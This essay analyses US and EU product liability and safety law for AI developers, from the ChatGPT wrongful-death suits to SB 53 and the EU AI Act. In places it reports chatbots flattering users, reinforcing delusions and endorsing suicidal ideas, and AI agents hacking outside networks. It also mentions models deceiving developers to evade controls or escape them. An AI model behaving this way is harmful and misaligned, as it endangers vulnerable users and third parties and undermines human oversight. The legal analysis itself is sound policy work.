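Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. Their complaint includes a fairly concrete safer design. They alleged that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to use it for conversations about self-harm, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also asked the court to order age verification, parental controls and refusals that users couldn't talk their way around.

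A defendant's use of an alternative design elsewhere in the same product is about the strongest evidence that the design is technically feasible. Its effects on users may differ, however. Refusing to reproduce a song does the user little harm, but cutting off someone who wants to talk about suicidal thoughts could leave that person worse off. A jury weighing risks and benefits would have to consider that possible harm.

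OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the model had passed its safety tests before release. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's protections. Passing the company's own tests is evidence of care but, like following industry custom, doesn't settle whether the design was defective. A lot depends on whether the tests covered long conversations like his.

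Raine is now grouped with other suits against OpenAI. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 California suits against the company and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). A motion behind the order described eight of the suits, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which published the motion, cautions that the motion is a partisan account. By late July there were about two dozen suits. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years.

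These cases matter more than their number suggests because of California's burden of proof. If the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product and the plaintiffs prove that its design contributed to the harm, OpenAI will have to justify the design.

Two related cases concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The state suit is over her death and the federal suit is over his. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg declined to halt the federal suit while the state suit continued, as the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The suit over Adams's death is more like a claim over a dangerous capability, because she wasn't using the chatbot, and the victims of an AI-assisted attack usually won't be users either.

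### The features that other suits attack

Most of the later suits are also against OpenAI, and they differ in which part of ChatGPT they blame:

- Its tendency to go along with what a user believes. The coordinated plaintiffs allege that it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal ideas, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A man with bipolar disorder makes a similar claim in a July 2026 suit and blames missing safeguards. Presumably the safer version would challenge such beliefs or direct the user to help.
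- Its medical advice. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360 described the suit in *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.
- Continued access for a dangerous user. A woman sued in April 2026 because her ex-boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her while it fed his delusions about her. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).
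- Its response to a user who was planning violence. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI's defense in the Florida State case resembles the one that worked for the fertilizer makers after the Oklahoma City bombing. A chatbot company may have more trouble using it, because a hosted model processes everything the user types, whereas a fertilizer maker never sees its customer's plans. How much a company should monitor those conversations is a separate question, and monitoring reduces users' privacy.

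The stalking order is unusual because the judge imposed a safeguard to prevent future harm. But the plaintiff alleged that the harassment had already begun, so she was not complaining about an ability that nobody had yet used against her.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They mainly accuse the company of deception. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarize the claim as being that OpenAI presented its products as safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. The complaints also allege problems that would fit a design defect case, such as guardrails that are easy to get around, flattery and imitation of human emotion that keep people using the product, and release after too little safety testing.

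Some of the states' allegations directly concern dangerous capabilities. The states cite the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence of the risk from rogue agents, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. More than a dozen attorneys general had already asked the company to preserve documents about the intrusion, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A deception charge requires a misleading claim about safety, so it would do little against a developer that openly admitted what its model could do.

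### What the social media cases contributed

The practice of judging features one by one comes largely from lawsuits against social media companies. Those companies had a strong defense in Section 230, a federal statute that generally stops courts from holding an online service liable as the publisher of other people's content. Plaintiffs therefore began suing over the features that delivered posts instead of the posts themselves.

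In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the plaintiffs blamed a fatal crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. They argued that the filter and the app's rewards encouraged young people to drive dangerously fast. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was independent of its role as a publisher, and Snap could have removed the filter without deleting anyone's messages.

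A federal judge in California extended this approach in 2023, in a large group of suits over harm to young users. She examined the features of several platforms and held that some of the alleged defects could support product claims because they were closer to tangible property than to ideas or expression. Conway cited that decision in Garcia, but she also cited a California state ruling that Facebook was more like a service than a product.

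A case of this kind reached a jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* (2026). A 20-year-old woman alleged that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child because of features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. The Associated Press reported in *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026) that TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found that Meta and Google were negligent and had failed to give adequate warnings, and it awarded $6 million.

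This was a verdict on negligence, not on whether either service was a defective product. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had dismissed the strict product liability claims in the coordinated state cases in 2023. A plaintiff can therefore win a careless-design case even if the court doesn't call the software a product. But she would lose California's favorable burden of proof, because in an ordinary negligence case she has to prove the carelessness herself.

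But Kuhl rejected the idea that a feature is immune whenever it affects how information reaches people. In November 2025 she ruled that jurors could decide whether particular features had caused harm independently of the content the plaintiff saw. Separating features from content is easier for autoplay than for a chatbot, because switching off autoplay leaves every video unchanged, while training a model to refuse more requests changes what it writes.

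### Section 230 and free speech as defenses

Section 230 probably protects AI developers less than it protects social media companies. It covers information that someone else provides, and a chatbot composes its own answers. A developer could argue that those answers derive from the user's prompt and from text that other people wrote. That argument is most plausible when a model repeats a passage from a website. It seems much less plausible when the model writes new code to break into a company's network, because the statute treats anyone even partly responsible for creating content as a provider of it.

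The First Amendment raises a harder problem. In Garcia, the defendants argued that the Characters' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller was once allowed to challenge a law on behalf of its young male customers. But the defendants relied mostly on analogies to video games and social media, and in her view they did not explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

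Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. If a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that support some position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about expression. If they instead tell an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and let it work out what that means, it is less clear that a human has made such a choice. Conway thought the Characters' output was closer to the second case, and said she was not prepared to call it speech "at this stage". Another judge could decide differently, as could Conway if the question were better briefed.

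The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sides with defendants in *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, arguing that most AI development should count as editorial decision-making, which the First Amendment protects. It reasons that training, system instructions and safety mechanisms are all design decisions, so if calling something "design" were enough to avoid speech protections, almost nothing a model writes would be protected. It predicts that developers would then make models avoid controversial but lawful subjects, and that small companies would find the lawsuits hardest to survive.

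This is a good objection to the reasoning in Garcia but a weaker one to design claims in general, some of which R Street accepts. R Street would let a plaintiff sue over a particular design decision if she showed that the danger was foreseeable, that the company could reasonably have guarded against it, and that its failure to do so caused her injury. This test is close to section 2(b). R Street would also have courts consider whether users deliberately defeated meaningful safeguards, while still asking whether the company took reasonable precautions against foreseeable risks.

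For dangerous capabilities, the speech defense should be strongest when a person acts on information from a model, such as instructions for making a toxin. Courts have long been reluctant to treat information as a product. The defense is much weaker when an AI agent itself breaks into a network. The agent's commands are text, but the victim's complaint is about the break-in, not anything the agent expressed.

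### Bills that would settle the question

Legislators could declare that AI models are products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed roughly this in the US Senate in September 2025, in the *AI LEAD Act*. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. Two narrower proposals about AI agents followed that autumn, one from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy and one from Representative Lori Trahan. The European Union has already passed its own law, Directive 2024/2853.

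| Proposal or law | AI covered | Basis for liability | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Any AI system | Careless design, judged against a reasonable alternative; also strict liability for a defective condition | Harm, including financial and emotional harm |
| Model bill | Models capable of serious harm if they operate without meaningful human control | The state's existing defect tests plus listed factors | Harm |
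| Hawley-Murphy bill | AI agents | Reckless design, as Hawley described the plan | A hacking incident |
| Draft CLAIM Act (Trahan) | AI agents | Developer liability to third parties | Harm |
| EU directive | Software, including AI | Less safety than a person is entitled to expect or the law requires | Injury, property damage or loss of personal data |

The AI LEAD Act stays closest to the Restatement. Its test for careless design closely follows section 2(b), including the reasonable alternative design. The injured person doesn't need to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", an exception that the Restatement's drafters reluctantly included in comment e and that the bill would make a statutory rule. The bill also has a separate strict liability claim for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". The requirement to prove an alternative refers only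 to the carelessness claim, so a court might allow the strict liability claim without one.

Its definition of "design" addresses the problem that nobody chooses a model's weights. Design includes selecting training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. The drafting is awkward because the same definition limits design to "intended or known" characteristics. One way to reconcile the two is to treat an unexpected skill as part of the design once the developer knows about it. A capability evaluation that reveals the skill could then bring it under the law.

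The bill would also help the company that lost a week's revenue when an intruder shut down its network, since "harm" includes financial injury. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could seek injunctions, and the US attorney general could also seek civil penalties. But a developer violates the main liability section only if a failure or defect has already caused harm, so no attorney general could use that section against a developer merely because its model can break into networks.

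A capability-based duty could enter through one provision of the bill, under which a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is automatically defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. If another law required models that can break into computer networks to have a particular safeguard, a model without it would be defective as soon as the developer released it, although an injured person would still have to show that the defect caused her harm. Complying with the rule would count in the developer's favor but wouldn't guarantee that it won.

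Opponents of the AI LEAD Act fear that it would slow innovation and that uncertainty about liability would deter startups, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Supporters reply that companies will work harder on safety if they have to pay for failures. The bill borrows from a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for states, as Leake & Andersson note in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

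### Capability as a condition of coverage

Of these proposals, only the Future of Life Institute's bill uses capability to decide which models it covers. Its definition of a "frontier AI model", which the network-breaking model would easily meet, has two requirements. The model must work across at least two domains, such as language and planning, and it must have capabilities that could cause death, substantial physical injury, severe psychological harm or significant disruption of critical infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control.

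The bill's threshold may not separate the most dangerous models from ordinary ones, because many less remarkable models would also meet it. A companion chatbot, for example, can probably cause severe psychological harm. The bill also uses compute to identify developers, but it covers a company that controls a qualifying model even if the company trained the model with less than 10^26 operations.

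Once a model qualifies, the bill declares it a product, including when the developer hosts it as a service. A developer can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. Whether the model was defective still depends on the state's existing law, so a Texas plaintiff would presumably still have to prove a safer alternative and a California plaintiff would not. The court then has to consider several additional factors:

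- whether people had a practical ability to understand, direct and stop the model in time to prevent the harm;
- whether refusals, filters and other misuse safeguards were reasonably robust against jailbreaking and against removal through further training;
- whether the developer tested the model's dangerous capabilities and its controls before release, with enough rigor and independence;
- how it handled access, security, monitoring and incidents after release.

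These factors resemble good practice at a frontier developer. They list what a court should consider but not how much of it is enough, so a court applying the bill would still need something like the risk-utility test to decide whether another month of testing would have been worth the delay. The state of the art is also relevant, but matching it does not by itself protect a developer from liability.

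Harm remains a condition of liability under the bill. The liability section applies to a defective model "that caused harm", and the section on the bill's reach also begins with harm. If two developers release equally capable models without adequate safeguards and criminals exploit only one model, only its developer faces a claim, even though the other developer was just as careless.

One obligation begins earlier. Developers must keep evaluation results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after they release a model. If they fail to produce these records, a court hearing a later injury case may assume the missing records were unfavorable. This penalty still depends on a lawsuit, but it reduces the advantage of having poor records.

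The bill would give developers of open-weight models more responsibility than they might expect. It shifts liability to someone who substantially alters a model, unless the original developer should have known that releasing it would make the alteration possible. It is well known in the field that users can train refusals out of an open-weight model. The AI LEAD Act has a similar exception, but it depends on whether the developer authorized or reasonably anticipated the change.

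### The autumn 2026 proposals on agents

Hawley announced a plan for AI liability legislation after developers disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he told a Senate hearing. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that his planned bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and clarify that criminal hacking penalties apply to both. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill that Hawley and Murphy then introduced as imposing both civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents.

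Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than an unreasonable design. A developer that overlooks a cheap safeguard may be careless without being reckless. The case for recklessness is much stronger if the developer releases a model without protection after its own tests have shown that the model can break into networks. This gives developers an incentive not to run such tests.

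The criminal part might apply without a conventional injury, because hacking laws punish unauthorized access, which can happen without measurable damage. But something must still have happened to a real system. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the same hearing that criminal laws may be hard to apply because they often require proof of intent, a standard written for humans. He urged Congress to make developers strictly liable instead.

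According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that AI agents cause. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes it as a way for people who have been harmed to claim damages. The focus on third parties is useful because the consumer expectations test may not protect people who never used the product. But like the AI LEAD Act, the draft would compensate people for harm rather than set a duty based on a model's capabilities.

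A March 2026 draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn comes closer to a general duty. It would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, and would phase out Section 230, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The duty would depend on foreseeable harm rather than a demonstrated capability, although a test result could be good evidence that harm was foreseeable.

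### The European directive

American judges have avoided deciding whether software is a product, but EU Directive 2024/2853 says that it is, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the developer's servers. The directive also counts the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It replaces rules from 1985, and EU countries must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it's not obvious how many open-weight models from large companies would qualify.

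A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is closer to the American consumer expectations test than to section 2(b), and the injured person doesn't have to propose a safer design. Courts consider foreseeable use, applicable safety requirements and whether the product can keep learning after release. A better product on the market doesn't by itself make an older one defective.

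The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. Rules like these would help an American plaintiff who needs an expert to test an alternative way of training a frontier model.

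But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for professional purposes. A company whose network went down for a week can't use the directive to recover lost revenue. The directive also creates no claim over a dangerous capability that hasn't hurt anyone.

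Its treatment of updates fits hosted models unusually well. A manufacturer normally escapes liability for a defect that arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was still under the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts its model keeps that control for as long as anyone uses it. If testers discover after release that the model can break into networks, and the developer doesn't release an update that could make it safe, the developer can't use the model's condition at launch as a defense.

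## Where does the law already impose safety duties before anyone is hurt?

Product liability suits require a victim, but for about half a century American federal agencies have been able to make companies report and fix dangerous consumer products and vehicles before anyone gets hurt. The AI laws passed since 2024 also impose duties early, often before a developer releases a model. However, the American ones largely let developers choose their own safeguards.

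### Dangerous consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Act covers household goods such as the heater with no tip-over switch. Under section 15 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Substantial product hazards*, a defect is a "substantial product hazard" if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. Relevant factors include the severity of the risk, the number of defective units and the pattern of the defect. A company that has information reasonably suggesting such a defect must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the Act.

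"Immediately" means within 24 hours, although a company that isn't sure can usually take ten working days to investigate. After a hearing, the Commission can order the company to stop selling the product, warn buyers, and offer a repair, replacement or refund. It rarely needs to, because most companies agree to a recall.

The Commission explains what it means by "defect" in a regulation, 16 CFR 1115.4, which is part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2019). The definition includes design defects. To decide whether a risk makes a product defective, the Commission considers:

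- how useful the product is, and how much people need it;
- the nature of the risk, and who is exposed to it;
- how obvious the danger is, and whether warnings and instructions reduce it;
- whether consumers will foreseeably misuse the product;
- the Commission's own experience, and court decisions on safety statutes and product liability.

This is recognizably a risk-utility test. In two of the regulation's examples, a knife isn't defective, because it has to be sharp to work and its usefulness outweighs the danger, but a kite made of material that conducts electricity is defective if it can tangle in a power line while still within reach of someone on the ground. The material also makes the kite attractive, but presumably that benefit doesn't outweigh the risk of electrocution. A model's skill at finding security flaws is more like the knife's sharpness than the kite's material, at least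 when a defender is using the model.

Section 1115.6 covers a separate duty to report any product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. When deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, the company should consider how useful the risky feature is, the state of the art, whether alternative designs are available and whether it is feasible to remove the danger. It shouldn't wait for a death or serious injury before reporting. American companies therefore already have to consider alternative designs, and answer to a regulator, even when no one has been hurt.

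A heater manufacturer can't avoid this duty by ignoring reports of problems. The Commission treats a company as knowing what a reasonable investigation of those reports would have revealed. In 2023 a federal jury convicted two executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire, though customers had already complained of fires.

The Act does not fit AI well. It covers "articles" for consumers, and a hosted model is probably not an article. The Commission's power to order a fix also focuses on injury to people, so it would be of little use against a model that mainly threatens corporate networks.

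### Vehicles and the risk of failure

A car manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the cars' owners, and must normally fix the defect for free, even if it has not yet caused an accident. The federal vehicle safety statute defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen.

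Some Chevrolets and Buicks from the 1960s had a carburetor plug that could come loose and let fuel leak onto a hot engine. In *United States v. General Motors* (1977), the company argued that this defect had caused too few injuries to be an unreasonable risk. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed. It held that if a defect could start an engine fire, and more fires were sure to follow, the company had to recall the cars. In the court's view, Congress wanted to prevent injuries from known defects.

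The court had evidence from the road, because some engines had already caught fire, but it didn't require any particular number of drivers to have been burned. A regulator with only laboratory results would have a harder case, especially if the manufacturer could show that the test conditions were unrealistic.

In an earlier case about truck wheels, the same court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in ordinary use, without explaining the engineering cause. That approach would suit AI models, since researchers can often show that a model fails even when they can't find the reason in its weights.

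Recalls already extend to software. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its driver-assistance software let them roll slowly through stop signs. The company knew of no crashes or injuries, and it disabled the feature by sending the cars an update. A developer could remove a dangerous feature from a hosted model in much the same way, but not from an open-weight model.

### Claims by people who have not been hurt

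Someone who fears that a product is dangerous can complain to these agencies but usually can't win a lawsuit. In *Briehl v. General Motors* (1999), car owners claimed that their antilock brakes had a dangerous design but didn't allege that their own brakes had failed. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, reasoning that the owner of a product that has worked properly has no loss that the law will compensate.

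Judge Frank Easterbrook gave an economic argument for this rule in *In re Bridgestone/Firestone* (2002), where drivers sought compensation for the risk that their tires would fail. He argued that if manufacturers fully compensate everyone whose tires do fail, also compensating the other drivers would make manufacturers pay for more harm than they cause. The argument depends on injured people being fully compensated, which is doubtful if the harm exceeds the company's assets.

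To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must also show a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because the bureau had sent the false information to businesses. It rejected the same claim from 6,332 others, whose files contained the error but had not been sent to businesses. A sufficiently imminent danger can justify an injunction, but the risk of future harm alone doesn't justify damages.

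Buyers sometimes get around this by claiming that they overpaid. Toyota agreed to a settlement worth more than $1 billion with owners who said that reports of sudden acceleration had reduced the value of their cars. A few states also let people exposed to a toxic substance recover the cost of medical monitoring. Neither claim would help a company that fears an attack by a model that can break into networks, since the company bought nothing from the developer and nothing has happened to its network yet. A duty triggered by a model's capability therefore needs a public enforcer or a new statute that lets private parties sue.

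### The AI laws compared

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier developers, and the EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. The table also includes a California bill that the governor vetoed and a draft that US senators were negotiating in September 2026.

| Law or proposal | Trigger for coverage | Duty once a dangerous capability is found | Must safeguards be reasonable? | Enforcer |
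|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Follow the developer's own published framework and disclose the assessment | No | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | No | State attorney general and a new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | Much the same, with an annual outside audit from 2028 | No | State attorney general |
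| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | In effect, since the regulator can demand more mitigation | European Commission |
| EU code of practice | Signing the code | Go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable | They must be "appropriate", but the company sets its own risk criteria | European Commission, through the AI Act |
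| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Take reasonable care, and don't release the model if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | State attorney general |
| Senate draft | The most advanced capabilities | Design against catastrophic risks | Yes, but the term has no public definition | Commerce Department, with review by federal courts |

### California's SB 53

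California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), it mainly requires covered companies to publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law's computing threshold counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, and a company can come under the law as soon as it starts a large enough training run.

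A model's capabilities matter only if the law covers its developer. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. An attack in which an intruder directs the model step by step might fall outside the cyberattack category, and a week of lost revenue at one company almost certainly falls below the damage threshold.

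The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company tests for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how it applies safeguards in response. The framework must also describe how the company approaches "industry-consensus best practices", according to the Act's legislative digest. This requirement is much easier to meet than a duty to follow those practices.

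The developer then has to follow its own framework. For example, a developer might commit not to release a model that can break into well-defended networks until outside testers have failed to get past the model's safeguards. If it releases the model sooner, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If it had committed only to "consider appropriate protections", the same release might be legal. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

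The California Legislature knew that this left a gap. It wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment" of models, in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it didn't make such care a duty.

Most kinds of reportable incident require an injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, which caused no known physical injury, would not obviously count as reportable.

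Enforcement may be difficult too. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These rules make it riskier to hide a dangerous capability, but they don't require a developer to do anything about one it has disclosed.

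### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition.

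New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

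Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws share one regulatory template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the bill, uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The big difference is that, from 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The audit requirement partly addresses ARI's complaint, because the state no longer has to depend on leaks to learn that a developer broke its promises.

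But a compliance audit doesn't evaluate the design, so the auditor may have nothing to object to if the developer follows a framework that allows weak safeguards. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law encourages but doesn't require disclosures that meet or exceed industry best practices.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

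The AI Act comes closer to using capability as its trigger. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. Meeting the computing threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, which the developer can try to rebut. When the Commission designates a model, it can consider the model's benchmark results, autonomy and market reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

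Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can run its own evaluation of a model. If that raises serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can request further safeguards, or request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

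The code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. It is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories divide risks into tiers based at least partly on measurable capabilities, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They can develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, after leaving a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that might fail.

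A developer that found its model could break into networks would therefore have to choose safeguards that can withstand attackers. The code's examples are mostly changes to a model's design or release, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving access in stages. The developer has to justify its choices to the Commission's AI Office before any break-in occurs.

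This duty requires the company to make the model safer, but it differs from the design defect test. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to review, and neither the Act nor the code requires it to adopt every safeguard whose benefits exceed its costs. For example, if a saw's risk is already acceptable, an acceptable-risk rule doesn't require a $25 guard that would prevent $40 of expected injury, but the risk-utility test does. An acceptable-risk rule can also be stricter, because it can stop a company from selling a product that nobody knows how to make safer, which American courts almost never do.

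### SB 1047 and reasonable care

California came close to imposing a general design duty in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before releasing a covered model, whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would then have had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

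Under the bill, courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The list didn't include reasonable alternative designs, but a court could hardly have judged whether a safeguard was appropriate without asking what else the developer could have done.

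SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers before anyone was hurt, but after late amendments, the attorney general could seek the main civil penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If the state could show neither, a developer that had carelessly released a dangerous model could still have faced an injunction, but not a large fine.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not people used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of how the bill chose which models to cover, but a weak argument against requiring reasonable care. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and no duty of reasonable care.

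### The Senate draft of September 2026

In the fall of 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal version of that duty. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), developers of the most capable models would have to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court.

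A few days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. She could not determine what would count as "reasonable". A design defect test could define the term, but so could industry custom or a list of approved safeguards, and these would produce very different duties.

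It's also unclear whether the bill would cover the network-breaking model. Cruz described the bill as addressing biological and nuclear threats. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, wanted government laboratories to test for sophisticated cyberattacks as well. Law360 reported that she also published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks.

The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks. If those laws included tort law, Congress could create a design duty while preventing injured people from suing over bad designs. The consumer product and vehicle statutes partly avoid this, since complying with a federal safety standard doesn't automatically protect a manufacturer from a tort claim. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and dozens of other groups asked Congress to let states go further than federal law. They also wanted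 binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, and mandatory independent audits.

No text of the draft was public when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described it on September 14, and none appears to have been released by early December. The reported terms come mostly from unnamed aides and lobbyists, so they may not match any written version. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. President Trump had already suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

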